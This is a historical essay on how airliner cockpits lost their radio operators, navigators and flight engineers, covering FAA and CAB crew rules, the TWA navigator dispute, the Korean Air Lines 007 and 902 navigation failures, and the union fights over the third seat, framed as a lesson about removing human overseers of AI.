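# How airliners lost their radio operators, navigators and flight engineers, and what this suggests about removing human overseers of AI

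## Who watched what in an airliner cockpit

Airliners crossing the Atlantic around 1950 had four or five people in the cockpit, compared with two at the controls of a modern airliner. Radio operators left first, then navigators, then flight engineers. Regulators have recently considered cutting the crew to one pilot. The industry calls the number and kinds of people a cockpit must have the "crew complement". Airlines, manufacturers, unions and governments have argued over it on and off since the 1930s.

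Radio operators, navigators and flight engineers operated equipment, and machines or colleagues visibly took over that work. They also watched the gauges, the map, the sky and each other. It is less obvious what happened to the watching, which is the part of this history that is relevant to organisations now handing the checking of work from people to AI systems.

### A crew of five

Crews were largest on long-range aircraft such as the Boeing Stratocruiser, a four-engined propeller airliner. Pan American's version, introduced in 1949, needed a flight crew of five, according to SFO Museum. The captain commanded the aircraft and usually flew it. The copilot, or first officer, read the checklists, handled some of the controls and could take over. The flight engineer ran the engines, fuel, electrics, hydraulics and cabin pressure from a separate panel. The navigator worked out where the aircraft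 was, and the radio operator kept in touch with the ground, using Morse code over long distances.

American rules treated the last three as separate jobs. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Additional Flight Crew Complement for Foreign and Overseas Scheduled Air Carrier Aircraft* (1948) set out when an airline flying overseas had to carry each of them, and required each to do that job "solely". The Board, which wrote US air safety rules at the time, justified the engineer by arguing that the biggest aircraft had gained so many instruments and controls that a pilot could not watch all the critical ones. An engineer would take over the mechanical duties so the pilot could concentrate on flying, the radio and traffic clearances.

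The editor of the British magazine Flight rode in the cockpit when BOAC, Britain's long-haul airline, flew a new Stratocruiser home in late 1949. Props, Pistons and Old Airliners' *Flying a B.O.A.C. Stratocruiser* (2009) reprints much of the editor's account. At take-off from Seattle, the captain steered the nosewheel and pushed the throttles forward while the copilot held the control wheel and called out the speeds. The engineer followed the captain's movement on a second set of throttles and finished it on the captain's order. On the approach to New York, the captain called for each power setting and concentrated on the flying controls.

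Cruise was quieter, and the autopilot did some of the flying. The engineer usually kept the four engines at their permitted power and checked the gauges. Over an ocean, the navigator worked out the aircraft's position and gave it to the captain. He did this by measuring the height of a star with a sextant, or by calculating from the last known position using speed, heading and wind. The radio operator sent the position to the ground and wrote down the weather and clearances that came back. The pilots held the altitude and heading and looked out of the windows.

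### Five watching duties

That hour contains five kinds of watching:

| Watching duty | What there is to notice | Main watcher around 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | A fault in the engines, fuel, electrics, hydraulics or cabin pressure | Flight engineer |
| Flight path | A wrong height, speed, heading or rate of descent | The two pilots |
| Position | The aircraft is not where the crew thinks it is | Navigator over oceans, pilots elsewhere |
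| Outside traffic | Another aircraft on a converging course | The pilots, helped by anyone with a view out |
| The other crew members | A colleague's mistake or collapse | Everyone |

The table has no row for the radio operator because the job was mainly sending and receiving messages, though those messages mattered to whoever was watching position and traffic.

Pilots call watching for other aircraft "see and avoid". The practice continued after radar and air traffic control arrived. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, noted that US rules still required it of everyone operating an aircraft whenever the weather allowed. President Reagan had appointed the three to judge whether a new generation of jets could fly safely with two pilots.

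Crew members watch one another, which is called cross-monitoring, to catch slips such as a missed altitude and to detect incapacitation, which can be a sudden collapse or a gradual decline that colleagues may miss. Under the "two-communication" rule, one safeguard that McLucas and colleagues described, a pilot who gets no proper answer to two spoken calls takes the controls. *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on crew size, lists 51 pilot incapacitations in airline operations between January 1980 and July 1989. In each case, the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally.

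### Doing a task and watching it

Doing a task means taking an action, such as moving a lever, tuning a radio or plotting a line on a chart. Watching, which a person can do for hours without leaving a trace, means comparing what is happening with what should be happening, and speaking up or acting when they differ.

On the Stratocruiser's delivery flight, for example, ice began to form about an hour out of Seattle, at 19,000 feet. Heated de-icers were used to remove it, and the crew switched on the wing-inspection lights to see whether the heat was keeping up. Ice still built up on the propeller spinners and around the aileron hinges, the tail began to buffet slightly, and the speed dropped by about 20 knots. The crew decided to go lower.

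This difference is central to disputes over crew size because the usual workload measurements record pilots' actions but not their monitoring. When Douglas designed the DC-9-80, a two-pilot jet that the FAA certified in 1980, its analysts counted the observable tasks. They found fewer with the new automatic flight guidance system than with the older autopilot and concluded that workload had fallen. Two airline pilots who flew the aircraft told McLucas and colleagues that workload had dropped but that the system still needed monitoring. Douglas conceded that its method did not measure mental workload.

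When a cockpit loses a crew member, each of that person's watching duties can pass to someone else, pass to a machine, or lapse. A pilot might start reading the fuel gauges between other jobs, or a sensor might light a warning when the oil pressure drops. A lapsed duty does no harm if it is no longer needed, as with listening for Morse on an aircraft without a telegraph set. If the duty is still needed, the harm may not show for years, because on most flights there was nothing to see. A duty can also be split, so that a sensor detects the fault but a pilot still has to believe the warning and decide what to do, and perhaps nobody looks for the faults that have no sensor.

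### How a regulator sets the minimum crew

Before a new airliner can enter service in the United States, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The approval includes a minimum flight crew, the smallest crew with which the FAA accepts the type as safe to fly. Section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires this crew to be "sufficient for safe operation", given the workload on each member, how easily the right member can reach and operate the necessary controls, and the kind of operation the aircraft will fly. European rules had a nearly identical provision by 1981.

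The detail is in Appendix D to the same part of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA adopted in 1965 when it replaced a weight limit with a workload test. The appendix begins with six workload functions:

- flight path control
- collision avoidance
- navigation
- communications
- operation and monitoring of engines and systems
- command decisions

CustomsMobile's *Appendix D to Part 25*, a copy of the rules from June 2026, has the same six.

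The FAA then lists ten workload factors that make these functions harder or easier to carry out. Several concern the cockpit: how easy the controls are to reach and use, how noticeable the instruments and warnings are, and how far automation can isolate a failure without the crew's help. Others concern the work, including the number, urgency and complexity of procedures, the concentrated mental and physical effort, the monitoring of systems en route, and the communications and navigation load. The FAA also considers tasks that take a crew member away from their seat, emergencies that lead to further emergencies, and the incapacitation of a crew member.

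Four of the five watching duties correspond to one of the six functions in Appendix D, but the fifth, watching the other crew members, does not. Appendix D covers it only by requiring the manufacturer to show that one pilot can cope if the other is incapacitated. The manufacturer does not have to show that two people will catch each other's mistakes as well as three did.

In practice, manufacturers usually fix the crew size at the start of the design, according to the FAA guidance, which the agency's website still lists as active. Tests then check the manufacturer's prediction of workload. One tool is time-line analysis, in which analysts add up the time that tasks take in a stretch of flight and divide it by the time available. Forty-five seconds of tasks in a minute would be a workload of 75 per cent. The method suits visible actions such as control movements and data entry.

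More often, the manufacturer compares the new cockpit with one that airlines already use safely. Test crews fly realistic schedules through busy airspace and bad weather, with simulated equipment failures and one pilot pretending to be incapacitated. They then rate the workload against that of cockpits they know. The FAA acknowledges that this method is imprecise and asks for coarse rankings and a consensus of the certification team.

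Comparing a new cockpit with an older one is sensible, because years of safe service are about the best benchmark available. But if the older cockpit had already lost a watching duty, the comparison will not show that the new one lacks it too.

In the dispute over the DC-9-80, the FAA held that it could only accept or reject the crew a manufacturer proposed. But the Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union, thought the same law allowed the FAA to order tests of alternative crews.

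An aircraft's type certificate sets the crew it needs, but separate operating rules set how many pilots an airline must use. Section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires airlines to use at least two pilots. It also bars one person from doing two jobs at once if the flight needs both and each requires a certificate. A more general rule, in eCFR's *Second in command requirements*, requires a second pilot on large airplanes but exempts those the FAA has certificated for one pilot. An airline that wanted to fly passengers with a single pilot would therefore need a change to section 121.385 as well as a suitable certificate. The certification rules do not forbid a one-pilot airliner, but the FAA said in 1993 that it was reluctant to approve one.

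### Accidents per departure and per flight hour

All sides in these disputes cited the accident record. But a count of accidents means little without exposure, the number of chances for an accident. Analysts measure exposure in departures or flight hours, and the choice between them can reverse the result of a comparison.

Suppose a two-pilot fleet makes a million one-hour flights and has two accidents, while a three-person fleet makes half a million four-hour flights and also has two accidents. Per million departures, the two-pilot fleet has two accidents and the three-person fleet has four, so the smaller crew looks twice as safe. Per million flight hours, the same accidents give a rate of two for the two-pilot fleet and one for the three-person fleet, so the larger crew looks twice as safe.

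For US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980, which crew size looked safer depended on whether accidents were counted per departure or per flight hour. McLucas and colleagues calculated 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures with two-person crews and 1.73 with three-person crews. Per million flight hours, the rates were 1.58 and 0.96. The order reversed because the two-person aircraft made shorter flights. The rates imply that they averaged a little under an hour per flight, compared with nearly two hours for the three-person aircraft. Neither difference in accident rates was large enough to rule out chance.

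Most accidents happen near airports, so risk is usually better measured per departure than per flight hour. Flight hours make more sense for incapacitation, because a heart attack can happen at any point in a flight.

### Crew sizes since the 1930s

Cockpit crews grew before they shrank, and airlines often flew with more crew than the certified minimum. Most of these dates come from a chronology by McLucas and colleagues.

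- **1931:** Most US airliners fly with one pilot. The rules require a copilot only on aircraft that seat 15 or more passengers or weigh at least 15,000 pounds.
- **1933:** Two-person crews become general in US passenger service with the Boeing 247 and Douglas DC-2.
- **1935:** Pan American includes a flight engineer in the crew of its ocean-going flying boats.
- **1940:** The Boeing Stratoliner enters service with three people in the cockpit, although its certified minimum is two.
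- **1949:** Pan American's Stratocruiser has a crew of five.
- **1958:** The Boeing 707 enters service with a certified minimum of three. This Day in Aviation gives Pan American's first model a crew of four, including a navigator.
- **1965:** The FAA certifies the DC-9, a short-haul jet, for two.
- **1967:** The Boeing 737 follows with two, though several US airlines fly it with three.
- **1980:** The FAA certifies the DC-9-80 for two, and Boeing presents two-person cockpits for its larger 757 and 767.
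- **2026:** Two pilots remain the minimum for US airlines, in the rules as CustomsMobile reproduced them in February.

### Questions for each case

Five questions make one crew reduction comparable with another, and with the removal of human reviewers in other kinds of work.

When a cockpit job is cut, the airline saves salaries, the manufacturer gets an aircraft that is cheaper to run, and the union loses jobs. These interests are worth knowing, but they do not settle who was right. McLucas and colleagues thought it was a mistake to attribute the unions' case to job security alone, and equally a mistake to attribute the manufacturers' case to profit alone.

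Claiming that a crew member has nothing left to do is different from claiming that someone else can do that person's work, and each claim needs its own proof.

The evidence for removing a crew member may be a test before the change or the accident record after it. A test may have measured only how well the remaining crew performed their tasks, not how well they monitored the flight. Accident rates depend on the chosen measure of exposure, such as flights or hours flown.

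Each of the five watching duties may have passed to another person or to a machine, or it may have lapsed, and the outcome may differ from one duty to another.

A regulator can approve a smaller crew and never find out whether the approval was right. McLucas and colleagues reviewed the official files on 74 crew-related accidents from the 1970s and 1980 to see what part crew size had played, and found that none of the investigators had considered it.

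## Radio operators and navigators, replaced by equipment

Airliners carried radio operators and navigators because the radio and navigation equipment was too demanding for a pilot to operate while flying. Both jobs ended once manufacturers built equipment that a pilot could use from his seat. The navigators' union fought the change, and its 1961 dispute with Trans World Airlines (TWA) was mainly about whether the new equipment had eliminated the navigator's work or only moved it to the pilots.

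### Radio operators

Ocean flights in the 1940s sent their reports in Morse code, because a trained ear can pick out a faint on-off signal through static that would drown out speech. US domestic flights had mostly managed without a separate radio operator since two-person crews became the norm in 1933, because ground stations along their routes were close enough for voice radio.

Captain Ken Kahn, in *History of Trans-Oceanic Navigation and Communication at Seaboard*, describes the radio operator's job at Seaboard, an American airline that began flying the oceans in 1947. The operator let out a wire aerial about 50 feet long, with a weight on the end, and reeled it in before landing. In the early 1950s, high-frequency (HF) radios came on the market that let pilots speak to distant stations themselves. Seaboard's last operators left in 1954, when all its airliners had the new radios, according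 to *Radio Operators were employed 1947–1954* (2020), a list of the people who held the post. Other airlines took longer. Frow, in *Flight deck changes over 50 years*, recalls that BOAC's DC-7s still had a crew of six in 1958, including a navigator and a radio operator, and that most long-haul types had similar crews.

After voice radio was introduced, someone still had the tedious job of listening to hours of static in case the ground called. Selective calling automated this. Each aircraft has its own code, which the ground station transmits as a short burst of tones. A decoder on board recognises the code and sets off a chime and a light, and a pilot then answers. The pilots also took over talking to the ground and writing down clearances. Crews can't tell a broken decoder from a quiet frequency, so they ask for a test call at the start of a crossing.

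TWA said that its flight radio officers, who left before its navigators, had received much less severance pay than it was offering the navigators, according to Emergency Board No. 140's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1961). President Kennedy appointed the board's three members that October, when a strike by TWA's navigators looked imminent.

### Star sights and dead reckoning

A sextant measured a star's height above the horizon, which at any given moment is the same from every point on one large circle on the earth's surface. The navigator used an almanac to work out where the circle lay and drew the nearby part of it on the chart as a straight line. One reading placed the aircraft somewhere on that line. A reading of a second star gave a second line, and the aircraft was where the two crossed.

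Between these fixes the navigator used dead reckoning, which meant calculating the aircraft's position from its speed, its heading and the wind. Each new fix was an independent check on that calculation. If a star sighting showed the aircraft 20 miles south of its calculated position, the wind had changed or somebody had made a mistake, and the crew could look for the reason.

Jets made star sights less useful. Propeller airliners had usually crossed the Atlantic at night, but jets often left at hours that meant flying mostly in daylight. Flying west, they kept pace with the sun, so navigators had only the sun to measure, and it could not give a full fix by itself. Flying east, they might have only an hour and a half of darkness. Even before new equipment replaced star sights, the resulting errors were serious enough for the FAA to put special restrictions on some North Atlantic jet flights.

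### The dispute at TWA

TWA had been removing navigators one route at a time as radio beacons spread. When it took them off Paris–Rome in July 1953, they went on strike. The settlement recognised the airline's right to fly without them on any route. By 1958 TWA had also removed them from the routes between Rome and Cairo, Cairo and Bombay, and Bombay and Bangkok by way of Colombo. It still used navigators over the North Atlantic, because much of it was out of reach of ground-based aids.

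Doppler radar offered a way to cross it. A Doppler set sends radio beams down to the surface and measures how the aircraft's motion changes the frequency of the echoes. This gives the aircraft's ground speed and sideways drift, which a computer combines with the compass heading to estimate position. This is automatic dead reckoning, so errors build up. A compass error of one degree puts the aircraft about a mile off course for every 60 miles flown. Crews corrected the accumulated errors with fixes from Loran, a network of ground transmitters whose signals a receiver could turn into lines of position.

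The US military declassified Doppler in 1957, and the airlines chose TWA to adapt it for civil use. TWA wanted the pilots to operate both Doppler and Loran, which would leave the navigator's station with only a sextant and a radio altimeter. It argued that navigation had always been part of a pilot's job. Pilots navigated over land, and airlines had hired navigators for ocean flights only because pilots lacked the aids to navigate there. With the new equipment, pilots could take over ocean navigation.

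The Transport Workers Union, which represented the navigators, replied that this transferred the work rather than ending it. It wanted a navigator on every international flight on which a crew member had to determine fixes, drift, ground speed or compass deviation. The union was right that the work remained, since somebody still had to take the Loran fixes and correct the Doppler. TWA conceded this when it talked of returning the work to the pilots, but that did not show that pilots would do it badly.

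Other airlines already used Doppler, but they also carried a navigator who compared its readings with star sightings, so each method could expose errors in the other. TWA was proposing to drop both the star sightings and the navigator.

Emergency Board No. 140 refused to write the navigator's job into the contract. Nobody could yet tell how much of the work would remain once engineers had perfected the equipment, and the board did not want to fix the makeup of the crew in the meantime. It made no finding on safety. It also pointed out that the FAA would only be permitting flights without navigators, so if the navigators were removed, it would be because the airlines insisted.

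The board was more sympathetic to the navigators about money. TWA had argued that flight engineers, who were getting better severance terms elsewhere, deserved more than its navigators because the engineers' skills were not obsolete. The board thought this was backwards, since a person whose skill no longer has a market will need longer to find work.

| | Severance pay for TWA navigators |
|---|---|
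| Union's demand | Two months' pay per year of service, with no limit; $39,000 on average |
| TWA's offer | Up to 14 months' pay; about $18,000 on average for the 50 longest-serving |
| Board's recommendation | About one month's pay per year of service, up to $25,000 |

The board also recommended a company fund for retraining, paid careers advice, and up to six months' training for other jobs at TWA on at least three-quarters pay.

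By these figures, TWA was paying its 57 navigators nearly $900,000 a year in total, and the severance it was offering them would have cost about $1 million. The saved wages would have covered the severance in about 14 months, leaving aside the cost of the equipment.

### How an inertial system finds position

Inertial navigation systems (INS) reached airliners around 1970, and some early Boeing 747s carried three. Unlike Doppler radar, an INS works without sending or receiving radio signals.

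1. While the aircraft is parked, the unit finds which way is down from gravity and which way is north from the earth's rotation. This is called alignment.
2. The crew types in the latitude and longitude of the parking place.
3. In flight, accelerometers measure every change in speed to the north, south, east or west, while gyroscopes keep track of which way the accelerometers are pointing.
4. A computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, and adds up the speed to get distance travelled from the start.
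5. The computer compares the result with a list of waypoints, the points that mark out the route, and works out the steering that the autopilot needs to follow it.

In one dimension, with the aircraft starting at rest, the fourth step is

x(t) = x₀ + ∫v dt, where v = ∫a dt

Here a is the measured acceleration, v the speed and x₀ the starting position. The unit measures a, but the crew has to enter x₀. If a pilot types a latitude one degree out, the starting position is wrong by 60 nautical miles, and the calculated position stays wrong by roughly that much however well the sensors work. The unit can often catch a wrong latitude during alignment, because the effect of the earth's rotation varies with latitude, but it has no such test for longitude. Carrying several units doesn't help if they all start from the same wrong figure, because their calculated positions will still match.

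Two pilots at Sydney made such an error in March 2015, despite having a written procedure, in an Airbus A330 with a modern version of the system. ATSB's *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X, 9M-XXM, Sydney Airport*, the official Australian investigation, traced how the error got past each check. A message appeared after the wrong coordinates were entered, but it resembled one that crews see during routine alignment, and the captain believed that the routine message could appear twice. The first officer looked over the entries after inspecting the outside of the aircraft and did not notice the mistake. The crew then probably skipped two more checks, or made them with the map display on a setting that hid the error. They also missed a wrong heading on the instruments.

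### Rule 121.389

US rules had linked navigators to equipment since before the TWA dispute. The version in force in 1961 required a navigator wherever the crew needed star sights, or needed some other special method that the pilots could not manage from their own seats. In March 1972 the FAA revised section 121.389 of its regulations so that the choice was explicit. When an airliner outside the 48 contiguous states cannot reliably fix its position for more than an hour, it must have one of two things:

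- a crew member with a current flight navigator certificate
- approved navigation equipment from which each pilot, seated at his station, can reliably determine the aircraft's position

The FAA may also require a navigator, the equipment or both where the gap is an hour or less, after considering the aircraft's speed, the weather, traffic, fuel and other factors.

A new Appendix G required an airline to have at least two working systems at take-off. An INS had to keep its error to 2 nautical miles per hour or less on 95 per cent of flights lasting up to ten hours, which allowed an error of 20 miles after ten hours. The equipment had to signal its own probable failures. The airline also had to make evaluation flights and satisfy the FAA that the cockpit workload was acceptable. Some commenters on the draft thought these standards were unrealistic about how airlines would operate and maintain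 the systems and train crews. The FAA answered that airlines had already used them safely under its earlier guidance.

Under the appendix, the machine took over finding the position and had to meet a numerical standard for accuracy. Pilots took over checking it, and the only requirement for this was training in cross-checking, plotting fixes and detecting malfunctions. The FAA set no standard for how often they should catch an error. The required warnings concerned equipment faults, and nothing in the appendix called for a warning that a pilot had typed in the wrong starting point or that the autopilot was not following a working INS.

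Both halves of the arrangement were still in force in August 2026: *Appendix G to Part 121* and the requirements for a navigator's certificate in *Flight Navigators*, both in the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Korean Air Lines 007 and 902

Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 with three inertial systems and no navigator, left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983. More than five hours later, a Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, investigated again in 1993 after Russia released the flight recorder tapes (*The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

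The tapes showed that the aircraft had turned to a compass heading of about 245 degrees within three minutes of take-off and held it until the attack. Only an autopilot could have held it so steadily, and an autopilot following the INS would have changed heading along the route. The autopilot was therefore not following the INS, which ICAO concluded had not malfunctioned.

A switch on the autopilot selected either a fixed heading or the INS route. If a pilot selected INS, the autopilot locked on to the route only when the aircraft was within 7.5 nautical miles of it. Otherwise the INS mode was "armed", and the aircraft continued on its old heading. The crew had either left the switch on heading or moved it to INS when the aircraft was already too far from the route. In both cases little alerted them, because the panel that showed the autopilot's modes had no indication for heading mode.

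The correct position was available in the cockpit throughout. After 49 minutes the aircraft passed 12 miles north of Bethel, the last radio beacon before the ocean, and ICAO thought this alone should have prompted the crew to investigate. The inertial displays would have shown a growing distance from the planned track. But they would also have signalled each waypoint as usual when the aircraft drew level with it, however far away it was. Later the crew compared winds by radio with another Korean airliner, supposedly a few minutes behind on the same route. The figures were quite different, but neither crew worked out why. ICAO found the airline's training on the INS adequate and blamed poor awareness and coordination in the cockpit.

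ICAO reviewed similar errors on other flights. In May 1983, one flight strayed 250 miles and passed two waypoints before anyone noticed. Its crew blamed complacency, boredom and fatigue. On a 747 that September, the flight engineer questioned the position after about two hours, when the aircraft was about 60 miles off track.

A navigator's main job was plotting the position, so one on flight 007 would have had a good chance of seeing the error at Bethel. But a navigator would not necessarily have saved the flight. Five years earlier, another Korean airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace with a navigator on board, as George Rueckert, the American diplomat sent to collect the passengers and crew, recounts on HistoryNet.

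Flight 902, an older Boeing 707, left Paris for Anchorage on 20 April 1978. It was the captain's first flight on the polar route, but the navigator, Lee Kun Shik, had flown it more than 120 times. Near the northern tip of Ellesmere Island, the aircraft began to turn east and then south, so gradually that the crew did not notice at first. The captain later blamed a complete failure of the guidance system, an old-fashioned directional gyro. Lee eventually realised they were off course. He tried several Loran stations, but none responded. He mistook a coastline on the radar for Alaska and could not match his dead reckoning to any of his charts. A Soviet fighter fired on the aircraft, killing two passengers, and the captain landed on a frozen lake.

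Lee had few reliable sources to check his position against, and dead reckoning is little use to a navigator who has been misled about the heading. The crew of flight 007 had three working inertial systems, but nobody compared their readings with the planned route. Checking a position requires a second source and someone to look at it. Airlines had greatly improved the sources by 1983, but they had left the checking to pilots who had other things to do. These two flights are famous because of the Soviet response, and two cases are too few to show how often such checks failed.

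### Navigation errors since

Error rates from before and after the navigators left would be better evidence, but no published series seems to span the change. The closest available measure is the count of gross navigational errors over the North Atlantic, which are large departures from the cleared route. OPSGROUP, an organisation that advises crews on international flying, reports that these errors still occur regularly. The monitoring agency used to count departures of more than 25 nautical miles and now counts those of 10 or more, so the total could rise even if navigation got no worse. OPSGROUP also reports that corporate and private aircraft account for the most errors, followed by the military and then the airlines, but comparing their risk would require knowing how many flights each group made.

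Air traffic controllers have taken over some of the checking. The route now usually sits in a flight management system, a computer that guides the aircraft along the waypoints the pilots enter, even if they are wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation says pilots often learn of a wrong entry only when a controller points it out. The ATSB found that controllers' monitoring and help had reduced the danger to the A330 at Sydney in 2015 and to other aircraft nearby. That protection depends on a controller being able to see the aircraft and knowing where it should be. When radar service for flight 007 ended, Anchorage controllers had no duty to tell the crew their position. They had cleared the aircraft direct to Bethel without defining the track it should follow.

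## The required flight engineer and the Boeing 737 dispute, 1948 to 1981

Equipment replaced radio operators and navigators. Flight engineers got their jobs on US domestic routes because a regulator ordered airlines to carry them, and that order stood from 1948 to 1965. Some airlines then carried a third crew member on their Boeing 737s for years, although the FAA had certified the aircraft for two pilots. All sides made safety arguments, but contracts and strikes settled most of the dispute.

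### From repairing engines to watching them

The first flight engineers were airborne mechanics. According to FAA historian Nick Komons's *How Many Pilots?* (1981), Pan American began carrying mechanics in Latin America in 1933 because many airfields there had nobody who could repair an aircraft and certify it fit to fly. On the company's Boeing 314 flying boats, the engineer could reach and work on the engines during flight. By 1940 the job was changing, and TWA put engineers on its Stratoliners mainly to take over controls that the pilots would otherwise have worked.

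When four-engined airliners came into general use after the Second World War, US rules still required only two pilots on domestic flights. Pilots complained that the new cockpits were too much for two people, citing a count of the items that needed their attention.

| Aircraft | Items needing attention | Cockpit designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 (two engines) | 188 | Two pilots |
| Douglas DC-4 | 343 | Two pilots |
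| Douglas DC-6 | 445 | Two pilots |
| Lockheed Constellation | 629 | Two pilots and a flight engineer |

Lockheed had assigned 395 of the Constellation's items to the engineer and left 234 for the pilots, not many more than on a DC-3. ALPA, the pilots' union, wanted other manufacturers to do the same. This count is crude, because a gauge that needs a glance every half hour is weighted the same as the airspeed indicator, but it did show how far cockpits had outgrown the two-person crews that airlines had settled on in the 1930s.

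### The 1947 accidents and the 80,000-pound rule

Several four-engined airliners crashed in the first half of 1947, killing many people. In June, President Truman appointed a Special Board of Inquiry on Air Safety, led by James Landis. It recommended that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) consider requiring another crew member on such aircraft. The CAB held a three-day hearing that October.

ALPA and the flight engineers argued that two pilots could no longer keep up with the work. Traffic had grown, the aircraft were complicated, the radio needed constant attention and navigation was getting harder. They said all this tired the pilots and made accidents more likely. The airlines replied that domestic flights no longer needed engineers to repair aircraft at remote airfields, control engine power or keep track of fuel. Carburettors now adjusted themselves, and new instruments showed fuel flow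 and engine power directly.

Each company's opinion followed what it had already built or bought. In the chronology by McLucas and colleagues, Lockheed was the only manufacturer that did not oppose a third crew member, and Eastern and TWA, which had committed to the Constellation, were the only airlines in favour. Both airlines were going to pay for an engineer anyway, and a rule would make their competitors pay too, though they may also have believed the engineer was needed.

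The Board sided with the unions. *Additional Flight Crew Complement for Domestic Scheduled Air Carriers* (Civil Aeronautics Board, 1948) set a rule for domestic airlines that matched the one the Board made for overseas flights on the same day. From 1 December 1948, any airliner with a certified take-off weight above 80,000 pounds had to carry a flight engineer. Officials could also require one on airliners between 30,000 and 80,000 pounds if the aircraft's design or the type of flying made it necessary. The Board also decided that domestic flights needed neither a navigator nor a radio operator.

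The threshold excluded the DC-4, the aircraft that had caused the most alarm. It weighed 73,000 pounds and had been in most of the 1947 accidents. Komons suspects that the Board wanted to limit the cost to airlines, many of which flew DC-4s. He adds that the lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the crashes, directly or indirectly. The crashes were therefore not a good reason to worry about crowded cockpits, although the Board had others.

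In practice, the rule affected three types of airliner. The Constellation already had an engineer, and Boeing could still redesign the Stratocruiser's cockpit because the aircraft had not entered service. But airlines were already flying the DC-6 with two pilots, and it had no engineer's station, so the engineer would have to sit in the jump seat, a spare seat in the middle of the cockpit. In July 1948 American Airlines asked the Board to suspend the rule for the DC-6 during a scientific study of whether large aircraft needed engineers. American argued that an engineer in the jump seat would have nothing to do and would get in the way. Several other airlines supported the petition, including Eastern, which had favoured engineers at the hearing nine months earlier.

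The Civil Aeronautics Board turned American down in October without waiting for a study, and gave its reasons in *Additional Crew Complement Requirements* (1948). An engineer could relieve the pilots of mechanical jobs and, in a fire or breakdown, deal with problems that would otherwise take a pilot out of his seat. He could also make sure that ground mechanics fixed any fault the crew had found in flight. The Board thought these benefits clearly outweighed any difficulty in coordinating a larger crew, though one member dissented.

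The Board also maintained that an engineer would add to safety even from the jump seat. In April it had argued instead that the engineer would relieve the pilots of mechanical duties. From the DC-6's jump seat he could not reach the switches and levers, though he might well have been useful as an extra pair of eyes. But the Board required an engineer on the DC-6 without specifying his duties, on the ground that airlines should decide their own procedures.

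The airlines won two concessions from the Board, which limited the automatic requirement to four-engined aircraft and promised to change the rule if manufacturers produced a large aircraft simple enough to fly without an engineer.

### Pilots against engineers

The Board also let airlines decide whether a flight engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Eight airlines, including American, Eastern and TWA, followed Pan American in using mechanics. Braniff, Capital, Delta and Northeast used pilots with an engineer's certificate, and United used both.

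Delta chose pilots as its flight engineers because its managers expected pilots and mechanics, who belonged to different unions, to quarrel in the cockpit. They also thought a mechanic would resent watching younger colleagues become captains while he remained a flight engineer. At Delta, flight engineer became the first job on the way to copilot.

The expected quarrels broke out at the other airlines. ALPA refused to admit mechanics and set up a subsidiary union for them, which most of them declined to join. In December 1948 the American Federation of Labor chartered a rival, the Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA). Over the next ten years, the right to represent engineers at three of the airlines changed hands seven times. When FEIA members at United went on strike in 1955, the airline broke the strike after 51 days by replacing them with ALPA members.

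This made crew members less likely to catch each other's mistakes. Captains ordered engineers out of the cockpit. One pilot told Komons that crews at his airline had chalked lines on the floor to mark who was responsible for what. An engineer behind such a line could still read the gauges, but he had little reason to warn the captain that the plane was too low, and the captain was little inclined to listen.

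Jets made matters worse because a Boeing 707 or Douglas DC-8 could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s with no more pilots than one of those older planes needed. Pilots could not be sure that air travel would grow fast enough to keep them all employed. In 1956 ALPA opened its membership to all flight engineers, including mechanics. At the same time, it resolved that its members would not fly turbine-powered aircraft unless a qualified pilot sat at every crew station, which would exclude engineers who were mechanics but not pilots.

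ALPA made its case on safety. Jets flew higher and faster, so the crew had to work together more closely, and the union said this would be impossible with someone who was not a pilot. A third pilot could also take over if one of the others collapsed. This second argument had some force, since a mechanic could not land the aircraft. The mechanic's advantage had shrunk because nobody could get at a jet's engines in flight. He might still understand a fault better than a pilot would, which was useful when interpreting a strange reading. ALPA's case did not persuade the airlines.

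Some ALPA officials were uneasy. In 1958 the leader of its pilots at American called for an early convention to settle the engineer question and secure shorter hours on jets, according to *APA History*, published by the Allied Pilots Association, the union that now represents American's pilots. His counterparts at Eastern and Delta demanded that ALPA expel him. A regional vice president resigned over how ALPA was carrying out its policy on the third crew member.

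American's president, C. R. Smith, did not want to put engineers out of work, and he gave them the third seat on the airline's jets. ALPA would not accept this, and a strike would have grounded a very expensive new fleet, so American signed a second agreement that put another pilot in the cockpit. Other airlines followed. This fourth crew member sat in an observer's seat on full pay, with no meaningful duties. People in the industry called him the "featherbird", after featherbedding, the practice of keeping more workers than a job needs.

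In 1961 the National Mediation Board, the federal agency that handles labour disputes at airlines and railways, ruled for the pilots in a dispute over the third seat at one airline. Engineers at other airlines expected the same outcome and took action, and President Kennedy appointed a commission under Nathan Feinsinger to sort out the rights of the two unions. The airlines needed almost six years of strikes, votes and negotiations to return to three-person cockpit crews. ALPA, the pilots' union, helped by sending its members across the picket lines of FEIA, the engineers' union, to take the strikers' seats. By the end, ALPA controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines.

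It was reasonable to ask whether a mechanic or a pilot would keep better watch as the third crew member, and the answer affected safety, but the stronger union decided it.

### Weight and workload

The 80,000-pound rule outlasted most of this. In 1948, weight had worked well enough as a sign of a complicated cockpit. The Board knew of only three four-engined types above that weight that were in production or expected soon, and all three had complicated cockpits. Weight was also beyond dispute, since an official only had to look it up in the aircraft's papers.

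But heavy aircraft were complicated because manufacturers had designed them that way, and a manufacturer could design a simpler one. The rule would still require a flight engineer on it unless the Board first changed the regulation. According to McLucas and colleagues, military versions of the first jets did without the third crew position, while airlines had to fill it. Conversely, the DC-4 was 7,000 pounds too light for the automatic requirement, although its crew had nearly twice as many items to attend to as a DC-3 crew.

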